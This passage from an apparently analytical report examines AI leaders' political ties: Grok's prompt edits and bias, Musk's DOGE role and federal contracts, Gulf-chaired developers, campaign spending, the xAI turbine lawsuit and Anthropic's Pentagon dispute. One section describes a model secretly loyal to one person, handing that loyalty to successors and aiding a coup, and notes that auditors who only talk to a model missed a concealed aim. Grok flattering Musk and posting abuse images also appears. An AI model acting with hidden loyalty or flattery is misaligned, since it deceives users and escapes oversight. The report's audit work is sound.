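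xAI also uses Grok to write Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Musk launched against Wikipedia in October 2025. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two sites' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's text read as if a more conservative author had written it, against about half of Democrats. The pattern followed ideology more than party: the most liberal politicians moved further left and the most conservative further right. Republicans in races where Musk's campaign group, America PAC, had spent money got no extra tilt. If Grokipedia served Musk's electoral interests, that is one of the first places where it should show.

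### Instruction, edit, accident or hidden loyalty

These incidents have different causes, so they call for different remedies. The July 2025 line about politically incorrect claims was a deliberate instruction. Musk had publicly demanded a change, and xAI published the wording. Questions about the line should go to the people who approved it.

xAI says the May 2025 replies came from an unauthorised edit, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. Access logs would show who made the edit, and the date managers learned of it would show whether they knew at the time. The remedy is to require a second person's approval for edits.

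Grok 4's searches look like an unintended side effect of training. The model had no instruction to run them, small changes in wording affected whether they occurred, and any user who looked could see them in the product. The antisemitic posts seem to have resulted from a deliberate push towards bluntness combined with a coding mistake.

A hidden loyalty would be much more serious. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes a model that secretly works for one person while appearing to serve everyone. The head of an AI company could have staff train such a model, or do it with very few helpers once AI does most of the technical work. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The danger is greatest where armies and governments come to depend on the system. An openly loyal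 model would be worrying too, but officials could at least refuse to use it.

Suppose a procurement officer asks Grok to compare launch bids from SpaceX and a rival. An auditor could run a thousand such comparisons, then repeat them with the companies' names swapped. If the bid labelled "SpaceX" scored higher regardless of which company wrote it, Grok would be favouring Musk's company. The cause could be innocent, because SpaceX's strong launch record appears in every developer's training data, so the auditor would also need to test other developers' models. A much larger gap in Grok would be suspicious, especially if it persisted with the system prompt and search switched off, and if Grok never mentioned the name in its stated reasons. Training records showing that someone had rewarded such answers would come close to proving that the bias was deliberate.

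Outsiders can do only the first part of this. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which four teams investigated a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to have a concealed aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

There is no public evidence that Grok has a hidden loyalty to Musk, and some evidence points the other way. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Grok's responses to users described him as not a good person and listed reasons, including misinformation and labour practices at his companies. That November, its responses ranked him above LeBron James for fitness and level with Isaac Newton for intelligence. Musk blamed users for manipulating it. A model built to serve him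 in secret would presumably not produce flattery so absurd that it drew this much attention. Still, nobody outside xAI is known to have run an audit that would find a well-concealed loyalty.

### Musk's case for a "truth-seeking" model

Musk says he wants Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking" and presents this as a safety policy. In 2023 he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. He also said that training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. On this view, a model that learns to suppress true statements for political reasons has learned to deceive, and will do so on other subjects too.

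This is partly right, since most chatbots do lean left in published tests. Raters also tend to reward agreeable answers, so models learn to give the answers people want to hear, a recognised flaw in the standard training method. A developer who put truth above approval would be correcting a real problem.

Many political questions don't have a true answer. Whether abortion should be legal depends on values as well as facts, and so does what counts as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. When Musk had Grok's answer to the second question changed, he replaced one contestable judgment with another closer to his own. Climate change is a better test of Grok's accuracy, because the evidence is strong. Grok did worse on it than four of its rivals, by telling sceptics more of what they already believed.

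Musk's defenders can fairly reply that his competitors have values too. No developer can train a useful model without deciding what a good answer is. OpenAI and Anthropic both profess neutrality, but in Timoneda's tests OpenAI's system leaned liberal on abortion and agreed most readily with liberals. Anthropic's Claude refused nearly all users on that subject but took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives.

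xAI differs from other AI developers in how directly Elon Musk's complaints can change its product. Neither Sam Altman nor Dario Amodei is publicly known to have ordered a new answer to a specific political question, but neither argues with his own chatbot in front of millions of people, and they may influence their models in less visible ways. Musk's influence is unusually visible, and nobody at SpaceX can overrule him.

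### What published prompts and rules can settle

Publishing the system prompts let Willison check whether xAI had told Grok to follow Musk, and let reporters test old instructions against new ones. Few other developers have given critics as much information.

Publishing the prompt can't settle the dispute, though. The instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts came from code upstream of the bot, and Grok searched Musk's posts without any instruction to do so. A published prompt also leaves out the training data and the raters' guidelines, which have more lasting effects. A public record of edits shows when a sentence changed, but not who asked for the change.

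OpenAI and Anthropic publish longer documents on how their models should behave, called the Model Spec and Claude's constitution. Critics can hold the companies to the standards in these documents, which they can't do with a list of prompts. But the results for both companies show that a rule in favour of even-handedness doesn't make a model even-handed.

Regular measurement would help more than either kind of document. Timoneda has proposed that developers run his test at every release, which he says costs little, and report which users get an answer, how much the answer depends on the user's politics, and what a refusal conveys. This testing would work better if developers also kept old versions available to researchers. xAI has withdrawn Grok 3, so nobody can now repeat the comparison that revealed the change.

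## Leaders in public office and leaders who fund campaigns

Grok's political leanings matter more when officials rely on it, and US agencies began buying it in 2025. Earlier that year, Elon Musk worked for the government, advising President Trump on which contracts, offices and jobs to cut. At the same time, he ran companies that sold to federal agencies and answered to federal regulators.

That put him in a conflict of interest, a clash between an official's public duties and private interests. An official can have a conflict without having done anything wrong. Suppose an official owns $50,000 of shares in an AI developer and has to choose a chatbot for her agency. She has a conflict before she opens the first bid, and she still has one if she picks a competitor. Because nobody else can see her reasons, the law regulates the conflict itself, without requiring proof of a bad motive.

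### How US law handles a conflict

Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids officials in the executive branch to take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. It does not cover the president or vice president. An official in the chatbot buyer's position has several options:

- **Divestment:** she sells the shares.
- **Recusal:** she keeps them and lets a colleague choose the chatbot.
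- **Disclosure:** she reports what she owns, so that someone else can spot the conflict. This does not free her to take part.
- **Waiver:** her agency decides in writing that the holding is too small to affect her work, and she chooses the chatbot anyway.

Agencies often combine waivers with recusals. The Office of Government Ethics explains in *18 U.S.C. § 208* that an official may get a waiver for broad policy while staying out of decisions about a particular company. Agencies must release waiver letters on request, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal law. A recusal may leave no such record, because the official may simply skip a meeting.

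Musk was a special government employee, someone the government appoints for no more than 130 days in any 365. Congress created the category in 1962 because, as the ethics office's *Special Government Employees* recounts, lawmakers thought the government could not get expert advice if temporary advisers had to give up their private careers. Section 208 still applies to these employees, but they can usually keep their businesses and file their financial disclosures confidentially. These terms suit a cancer specialist who advises a drug regulator for two weeks a year much better than they suit a man whose companies deal with a dozen agencies.

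### Musk's post in the White House

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on January 20, 2025, and Musk left the government at the end of May. Musk ran DOGE in public, but he did not legally run it, according to Fisher's *Declaration of Joshua Fisher* (2025), a sworn statement that the White House filed in court that February. It described Musk as a senior adviser to the president and an employee of the White House Office who could advise Trump and pass on his instructions but had "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk is a Trump adviser, not a DOGE employee*. About two weeks later, Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE.

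Fourteen states had already sued, arguing that Musk was exercising major government powers without Senate confirmation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *New Mexico v. Musk*. In May 2025 a judge allowed the case against him and DOGE to continue. If Musk only gave advice, the agency heads who signed each cut were accountable for it. If he made the decisions, senators should arguably have had the chance to question him under oath about xAI before he started.

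The government did not pay Musk. He received ethics training and planned to file a confidential financial report, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). He did not have to sell any assets. The White House relied on recusal and left Musk to make the first judgment about whether he had a conflict. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt said he would excuse himself if he came across one, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Trump made the same promise on television.

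Don Fox, formerly the top lawyer at the Office of Government Ethics, remained concerned, saying that Musk could "change hats by the hour as it suits him", according to Central Florida Public Media's *Elon Musk's role in government raises conflict of interest issues* (2025). A waiver would have listed the areas in which Musk could work despite his holdings and given the White House counsel's reasons. The White House instead pointed to his pledge and said that he was obeying the law, NBC Los Angeles reports in *How the White House is handling Elon Musk*.

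DOGE's own use of Grok raises the most direct question about xAI. Reuters reported in May 2025 that DOGE staff were using a version of the chatbot to analyse government data and had encouraged officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use it too. The department denied that DOGE had pushed any product on its staff. Reuters could not establish whether Musk was involved, and whether he violated section 208 depends on that. If his staff chose Grok without him, he may have broken no rule, although his company still gained a foothold in government.

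### The $200 million defence award

On July 14, 2025, about six weeks after Musk left, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). xAI may have received much less than that. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reports that xAI announced "Grok for Government" and a place on a federal supplier list the same day. Any federal agency could then buy its products.

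Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat and longtime critic of Musk, asked that September whether he had received "undue consideration". Her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025) cites a former Pentagon contracting official who said xAI "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. Warren also asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he was in government, and whether DOGE had reviewed it. The Pentagon told reporters only that it would reply to her directly, and xAI did not comment, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*. The Pentagon had posted no contracting records for any of the four deals.

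The official's account shows that adding xAI late was unusual, but it doesn't show that Musk influenced the decision, and other facts point away from favouritism. Three competitors also won contracts with the same ceiling, and OpenAI had announced its own in June, according to a report carried by SpaceWar. Musk and Trump had quarrelled bitterly in public that month, so Trump had less reason to reward him in July than in January. The Pentagon may also have added xAI as a fourth supplier because it had just released a strong model.

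The evidence of political help is better at the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the GSA had dropped xAI from a planned deal after Grok's antisemitic posts, and that staff later received an internal email with instructions from the White House to restore it "ASAP". In September the GSA agreed to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents each over 18 months. The email suggests that someone senior overruled the agency's decision, but it does not show who, or whether Musk had asked. OpenAI and Anthropic had already offered their products for a dollar, so the price was not a special favour to the government or to xAI.

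In February 2026 the Pentagon reportedly agreed to let Grok into classified systems. Warren (2026) objected in a letter citing press reports that a National Security Agency review had found security concerns specific to Grok. The Pentagon's head of responsible AI had reportedly also circulated warnings about Grok, and had resigned partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. If those reports are right, officials were warned and went ahead anyway, which is serious whoever owns the company. But the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time and may simply have wanted another supplier.

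Documents could settle much of this. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and plan to examine Musk's federal contracts and his work at DOGE, according to UA.News' *Ілон Маск пожертвував понад $515 млн на підтримку республіканців у США* (2026). A committee majority can subpoena the emails that Warren could only request.

### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and friend of Musk's, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. Like Musk, he was a special government employee. Sacks invests in AI companies and does not run one, but his case shows what the White House could have asked of Musk.

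| Remedy | Musk | Sacks |
|---|---|---|
| Divestment | None required; he kept his companies | Sold most of his cryptocurrency and AI holdings, including a stake in xAI |
| Recusal | Promised, with Musk to identify the conflicts | Waivers let him work on policy for both industries |
| Disclosure | Confidential | Confidential, but the published waivers describe some holdings |
| Waiver | None made public | One for cryptocurrency in March 2025, another for AI in June |

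Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related holdings, including $85 million that was his. The waivers said that his remaining holdings were too small a part of his wealth to affect his work. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held, at least 449 of which had some link to AI. The waivers had classified most of those as software or hardware companies. Sacks rejected the report's conclusions, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules and that the job had cost him money.

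Sacks's arrangement was better than Musk's in one respect, because reporters could compare his waiver letters with his investments and argue about the result. But the waivers also allowed him to legally shape policies that might raise the value of his remaining shares, and the White House that granted them also wanted his advice.

### When the leader is part of the state

Recusal works only if an official can step aside and let someone independent decide. That is hard to imagine in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, where the men who chair the leading AI companies also help run the state.

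Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres and AI models. He is a brother of the president of the United Arab Emirates, and has been the country's national security adviser since 2016 and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi since 2023. He also chairs the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 and became its chair. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which he also chairs, owns the company. He has been prime minister since 2022 and heads the board of the national AI authority.

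If the tester in the hospital example worked at Humain, and the chief executive wanted to release the model despite her report, the person above him would be the company's chair, the crown prince. The crown prince also chairs the regulator she might turn to, no elected parliament can summon him, and only his father, the king, outranks him. Tahnoon's position is similar, except that the ruler above him is his brother. In theory, either ruler could dismiss the leader below him, but the public cannot learn why a ruler kept or removed a relative, and cannot demand an explanation.

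High office can also block lawsuits abroad. The fiancée of the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi sued Mohammed bin Salman in Washington, where a judge dismissed the case in December 2022. The US government had told the court that he was immune as a head of government, a post he had held for less than two months. He has denied ordering the killing. The companies such leaders run have weaker protection, because US courts can usually hear claims about a foreign state's commercial dealings.

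Outsiders still have some power over G42 and Humain because both companies need American chips. Under US pressure, G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42's removal of Chinese equipment is a rare case of outside pressure changing what a state-linked developer did. But the removal served US security interests, and it does not show that the US government would use the same power to delay an unsafe model.

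That check depends on American officials judging the licences on their merits. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that, four days before Trump's 2025 inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and there is no public proof that the purchase affected the chip approvals. Section 208 could not have required Trump to step aside, because it exempts the president.

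Gulf money also reaches the American developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund that Tahnoon chairs, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX bought it. Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in July 2025 that accepting Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, and that he was unhappy about this but thought the company needed the capital. A minority investor cannot order a developer to release a model, but it has some influence because it can decline to join the next funding round.

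### What AI leaders spent on the 2026 elections

Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 elections, most of it through America PAC, his own political action committee, according to Wright and Leeds-Matthews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*. America PAC is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not give money to candidates. He spent far more in the next cycle:

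| Donor | Amount, 2025–26 | Whose money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $515 million before a refund | His own | Electing Republicans |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists | $116 million | Credited to the two men | Mainly Republicans; lighter AI regulation |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | $50 million | Their own | Mainly Republicans; lighter AI regulation |
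| Meta | $65 million planned | The company's | State candidates friendly to the industry |
| Anthropic | About $40 million | The company's | Stricter AI regulation |

Musk's total comes from filings the Federal Election Commission released on December 3. America PAC returned $20.3 million to him after the election, according to EFE's *Elon Musk donó más de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (2026), which leaves about $495 million. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) gives a lower figure from the same day, when some committees had not yet filed.

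The figures for Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans come from *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Half of the Brockmans' money went to Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light federal regulation, and half went to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. Leading the Future and its affiliates reported raising $125 million in the second half of 2025, and Andreessen and Horowitz were also among the largest donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) explains that the network includes a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

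Meta concentrated on the states, which have passed most of the country's AI laws. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million through four committees. Anthropic backed the opposing side, announcing a $20 million gift to Public First Action that same month. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) later examined the records and found that Anthropic had supplied half of the group's $80 million.

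Anthropic's spending deserves the same scrutiny as its rivals'. Anthropic already publishes detailed safety policies, so it may find new rules cheaper to follow than its competitors do. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of scaring people to capture its regulators. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempts smaller companies. That exemption weakens the accusation, but the law still covers Anthropic's largest rivals, and Anthropic could profit from a rule even if it sincerely supports it.

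### What the money bought

Musk's campaign spending gained him little. Republicans lost control of both houses of Congress, and only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won. America PAC had spent $640,000 on those two. He spent at least $215 million supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, who received just under 43% of the vote. The BBC found a lower rate of defeat, with 44 losses among 106 candidates, according to The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed*, but its count probably includes candidates on whom he spent very little.

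Musk told the New York Times conference in November that he felt "pretty foolish", but added that the result might have been much worse without him, which nobody can rule out. His money also became a campaign issue. Paxton's opponent, James Talarico, accused Musk of trying to buy a senator.

The two AI networks seem to have done better. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These win rates are weak evidence of which network was more persuasive, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

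The clearest contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, but Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

Campaign donors cannot be sure that the politicians they help elect will vote as they want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". Donors may still value access to such politicians, because blocking a bill in Congress takes fewer allies than passing one. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can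 usually stop a bill.

The fight over Bores also led to an unusual check on a leader's political spending. Brockman dropped his plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected strongly. They had no formal say over how he spent his own money, but they used the power they have because OpenAI depends on them. Its directors had learned of that power in November 2023, when employees helped bring back Brockman and other leaders.

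### Why the conflict rules do not reach donors

Section 208 applies to people who work for the government. A donor who holds no office has no official duty that could conflict with his financial interests, so Section 208 never requires him to sell or disclose them, recuse himself or seek a waiver, however much his company depends on federal decisions. Allison and Hull note in *Musk's donations top $445 million in push for Republicans in US midterms* that federal agencies regulate most of Musk's businesses and would have to review a merger of Tesla and SpaceX.

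Federal law bars companies with federal contracts from contributing to federal campaigns. The ban doesn't extend to a contractor's owner, so Musk can fund America PAC even though SpaceX cannot. Anthropic, which has also held federal contracts, gave to an advocacy group rather than directly to a campaign. Whether the ban covers such gifts depends on what the money is for.

A board has no general right to approve what its chief executive does with his own money. SpaceX's directors could complain that Musk's donations had angered the party that will run Congress, but he could ignore them. Meta's and Anthropic's boards have more authority over their companies' political spending, since it comes out of company funds. But US law doesn't require a shareholder vote on such spending, and for about a decade Congress has stopped the SEC from making listed companies disclose it.

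Three developers bid on a hypothetical $90 million contract for an AI system to help the Department of Veterans Affairs process disability claims. The head of the first works part-time for the White House, the head of the second gave $100 million to help elect the president's party, and the head of the third has no political ties. A panel of career staff scores the bids within two points of each other, and a political appointee makes the final choice.

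If the official's company wins the contract, the award can be checked against rules. The official must have stayed out of the decision, and knowingly taking part would be a crime. Procurement rules may bar the award if his post let him influence it. A losing bidder could ask investigators to find out whether he had spoken to the appointee.

If the donor's company wins the contract, the donor could have telephoned the appointee that week to discuss AI policy without breaking any conflict rule. The appointee could have favoured him out of gratitude, or in the hope of another donation, without either of them mentioning the money. To prove bribery, prosecutors would generally need to show an explicit exchange of the money for the contract. On paper, the award would look the same as one to the neutral company, and it might be just as fair.

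It would help to hide the bidders' names from the appointee, where the product allows it, and to require her to give written reasons whenever she departs from the panel's ranking. A bolder reform would make bidders declare large political gifts by their owners. The Obama administration drafted a similar order in 2011 but never issued it, and Congress then prohibited agencies from demanding the information. Opponents argued that disclosure would help officials punish companies for their owners' politics. That fear is reasonable for someone who gave $5,000 and whose name the contracting officer wouldn't recognize. It is less reasonable for Musk, because every official who handles a SpaceX bid already knows which candidates he funded.

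## Whether political ties change how the law is enforced

This section examines the claim that regulators or prosecutors treat a company differently because of its leader's political standing. Political influence is harder to see in law enforcement than in purchasing, because a government has to sign a contract to buy from a company but can favor it in enforcement by not acting.

### Favour, retaliation and agreement

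Suppose two companies each run 30 gas turbines at a data centre without a permit, and the neighbours sue both. One owner gave $100 million to help elect the president, and the other has no political ties. If the Justice Department asks the courts to dismiss both suits because it wants more data centres, the donor benefits from a policy that applies to everyone. If it helps only the donor's company because of the donation, that is favouritism. If the other owner criticises the president and inspectors then start visiting her data centre every week, that is probably retaliation.

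Several kinds of evidence help to tell these apart:

| Evidence | Suggests favour or retaliation | Suggests ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Similar companies | Officials treated them differently | Officials treated them alike |
| Timing | Treatment changed when the leader's standing changed | Treatment followed an earlier rule |
| Procedure | Senior officials overruled staff or skipped required steps | Staff followed the usual steps |
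| Scale | The response went well beyond the stated problem | The response fitted the problem |
| Stated reasons | Messages mention loyalty or criticism | Messages discuss the facts of the case |

Comparing how the government treats the same company before and after its leader's standing changes can help show whether political ties matter. During his quarrel with Elon Musk in June 2025, President Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts of Musk's companies. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. The quarrel put SpaceX at risk within days, but the government's dependence on its rockets protected it.

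US courts have a test for whether the government has retaliated against speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this test in a case that Anthropic brought against the Pentagon. Anthropic must show that the law protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have responded the same way even without the speech.

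Favour has no equivalent test. The company that benefits won't sue, and outsiders usually cannot make a prosecutor bring a case.

### The gas turbines near Memphis

xAI's Colossus II data centre in Memphis gets power from a gas plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP brought a "citizen suit" against xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, claiming that they had built and run the plant without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires.

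The number of turbines at xAI's Southaven plant has grown. The NAACP's complaint listed at least 27 in early April, with at least 495 megawatts of capacity, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports 59 in July, and Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports 69 in October. These counts exclude xAI's first Memphis site, where the company ran as many as 35 turbines, later removing 20 and obtaining permits for the other 15. The NAACP says the Southaven plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, an estimate no court has yet tested.

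xAI argues that the turbines are exempt because they stand on trailers and are therefore mobile. Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted this in 2025 and told the company it needed no permits. The state lets such turbines run for up to 12 months, and it recently gave some of them five more. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had taken the opposite view in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

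On June 15, the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side and have it dismissed. It made three main arguments:

- The executive branch, not private groups, has ultimate responsibility for enforcing federal law.
- Mississippi issues the permits, and it had decided that xAI didn't need one.
- The suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by seeking to cut off power to AI that supports military operations, a passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026).

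To support the third argument, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the military uses a version of Grok for intelligence and targeting. US forces had used it in operations in Iran.

A sudden loss of power could disrupt something the military needs. But the NAACP had asked the judge to stop the turbines only until xAI went through the permit process. The Justice Department could have asked her to protect the military's share of the power without ending the case. Anthropic also rents capacity at Colossus II, so the plant that the department was defending on security grounds helps serve a company that the Pentagon had declared a security risk three months earlier.

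Judge Debra Brown let the department join the suit on October 19 but refused to dismiss it. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would let the government end a citizen suit on its own, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. She wrote that Congress meant to let people sue even when governments "for whatever reason" decline to enforce the act, and she did not consider the national-security concerns relevant.

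On October 30 she also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, that the NAACP has the right to sue, and that citizen suits are constitutional. She had not yet decided whether to stop the turbines while the case continued. xAI said in August that it would replace the turbines with a larger plant that has permits, which could take at least a year. A final ruling against the company might therefore come after most of the turbines are gone.

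The department intervened on behalf of xAI, whose owner was one of the largest donors to the president's party. A lawyer for the NAACP's side called the department's argument "unprecedented". If she is right, the government made an unusual effort for xAI. But the Trump administration also wants quicker approval for data centres in general, and its view that private groups should not control federal enforcement would help any polluter. The EPA's position in January is evidence against a general policy of protecting xAI, though the agency does not appear to have acted on that position.

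The best comparison would be a citizen suit against another developer's unpermitted plant. If the department stayed out of that suit, political favouritism would become a much more plausible explanation, unless the other plant had no military use.

Mississippi had its own reasons to be lenient. xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven, and Governor Tate Reeves supported dismissing the suit, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*. A state might treat any employer of that size the same way.

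### Official action over Grok's images

Many governments had to respond to the same conduct when Grok produced a flood of sexualised images of real people on X in the winter of 2025–26. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The table counts days from December 31, the start date given in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*.

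| Authority | Legal basis | First block or formal investigation | Possible penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Rules against pornography on online services | Blocked Grok after 10 days | Loss of access | Restored access on February 1 after X promised safeguards |
| Malaysia | Communications law against obscene content | Blocked Grok after 11 days | Loss of access | Restored access on January 23 |
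| UK | Online Safety Act | Investigation after 12 days | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue | No fine appears to have followed |
| California | State laws on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | Investigation after 14 days | Court orders and civil penalties | No penalty appears to have followed |
| European Union | Digital Services Act | Investigation after 26 days | Up to 6% of worldwide revenue | No decision announced |
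| US federal agencies | Take It Down Act and consumer-protection law | None announced | Prison for individuals; civil penalties for companies | No case appears to have followed |

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, perhaps because blocking a service requires much less evidence than fining it. Both countries had blocked websites over sexual content before, so their speed doesn't suggest hostility to Musk. The blocks probably put more immediate pressure on xAI than any investigation did, but they ended within a month and did the company little harm.

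The EU's case concerns whether X prepared for the risks of Grok's features. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) explains that X had to assess those risks, reduce them, and send the European Commission a report before launching any feature that seriously changed them. In the hospital example, a similar rule would require the developer to examine the danger before Thursday. A Commission spokesman had already called the images "illegal" in early January, according to NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'*. Eleven months without a decision looks slow after such a clear statement, but the Commission's first case against X took about two years, so politics may not be the reason.

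That earlier case ended in a €120 million fine on December 5, 2025, over paid verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. The White House and Vice President JD Vance called the fine an attack on free speech. Later that month, Trump restricted US travel for Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the law, as El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026) recounts. The US also barred Imran Ahmed, a British campaigner whose organisation later published one of the main counts of Grok's images.

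The travel restrictions did not stop the Commission from opening the Grok case a month later. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the earlier violations, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). American pressure may still affect the size or timing of any fine over the images, but that will be hard to judge until the Commission decides.

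The US response looks like part of a general policy of opposing European penalties on American technology companies, rather than protection for Musk. Trump had also threatened trade action in September 2025 after the EU fined Google, whose leaders had not funded his campaign on anything like Musk's scale. Not everyone in the administration was indifferent to the images. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said in January that Vance had agreed with him that they were unacceptable.

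If any regulators have shown favour, US federal agencies are the more likely ones. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. On January 12, while other governments were blocking or investigating Grok, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks.

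Reasons other than political ties could explain the lack of a federal case. The act's requirement that platforms remove such images within 48 hours took effect only in May. Prosecutors would also have to decide whether xAI, the user, or both had published a picture that Grok posted on request. Investigations can also stay secret for months.

American states have been more active. Thirty-five attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI in January, and New Mexico sued on December 1. The officials who opened the California and New Mexico cases are Democrats who might gain politically from confronting Musk, so their motives are open to question too. But New Mexico had already sued Meta and Snap over harm to children, and California has sued OpenAI over the security of its tests. Both states therefore appear willing to act against technology companies whatever the politics of the companies'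 leaders.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to remove its limits on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which barred Claude from carrying out lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without human involvement, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

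On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, calling it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Just over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. He formally made the risk designation on March 3, under two laws.

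Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns.

**The government's reasons.** Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set out most of them in a four-page memo and later court statements:

1. Anthropic's terms restricted the military beyond what the law required. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint should make military decisions, and a supplier should have no veto.
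2. Anthropic wanted a role in operations. Michael said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits.
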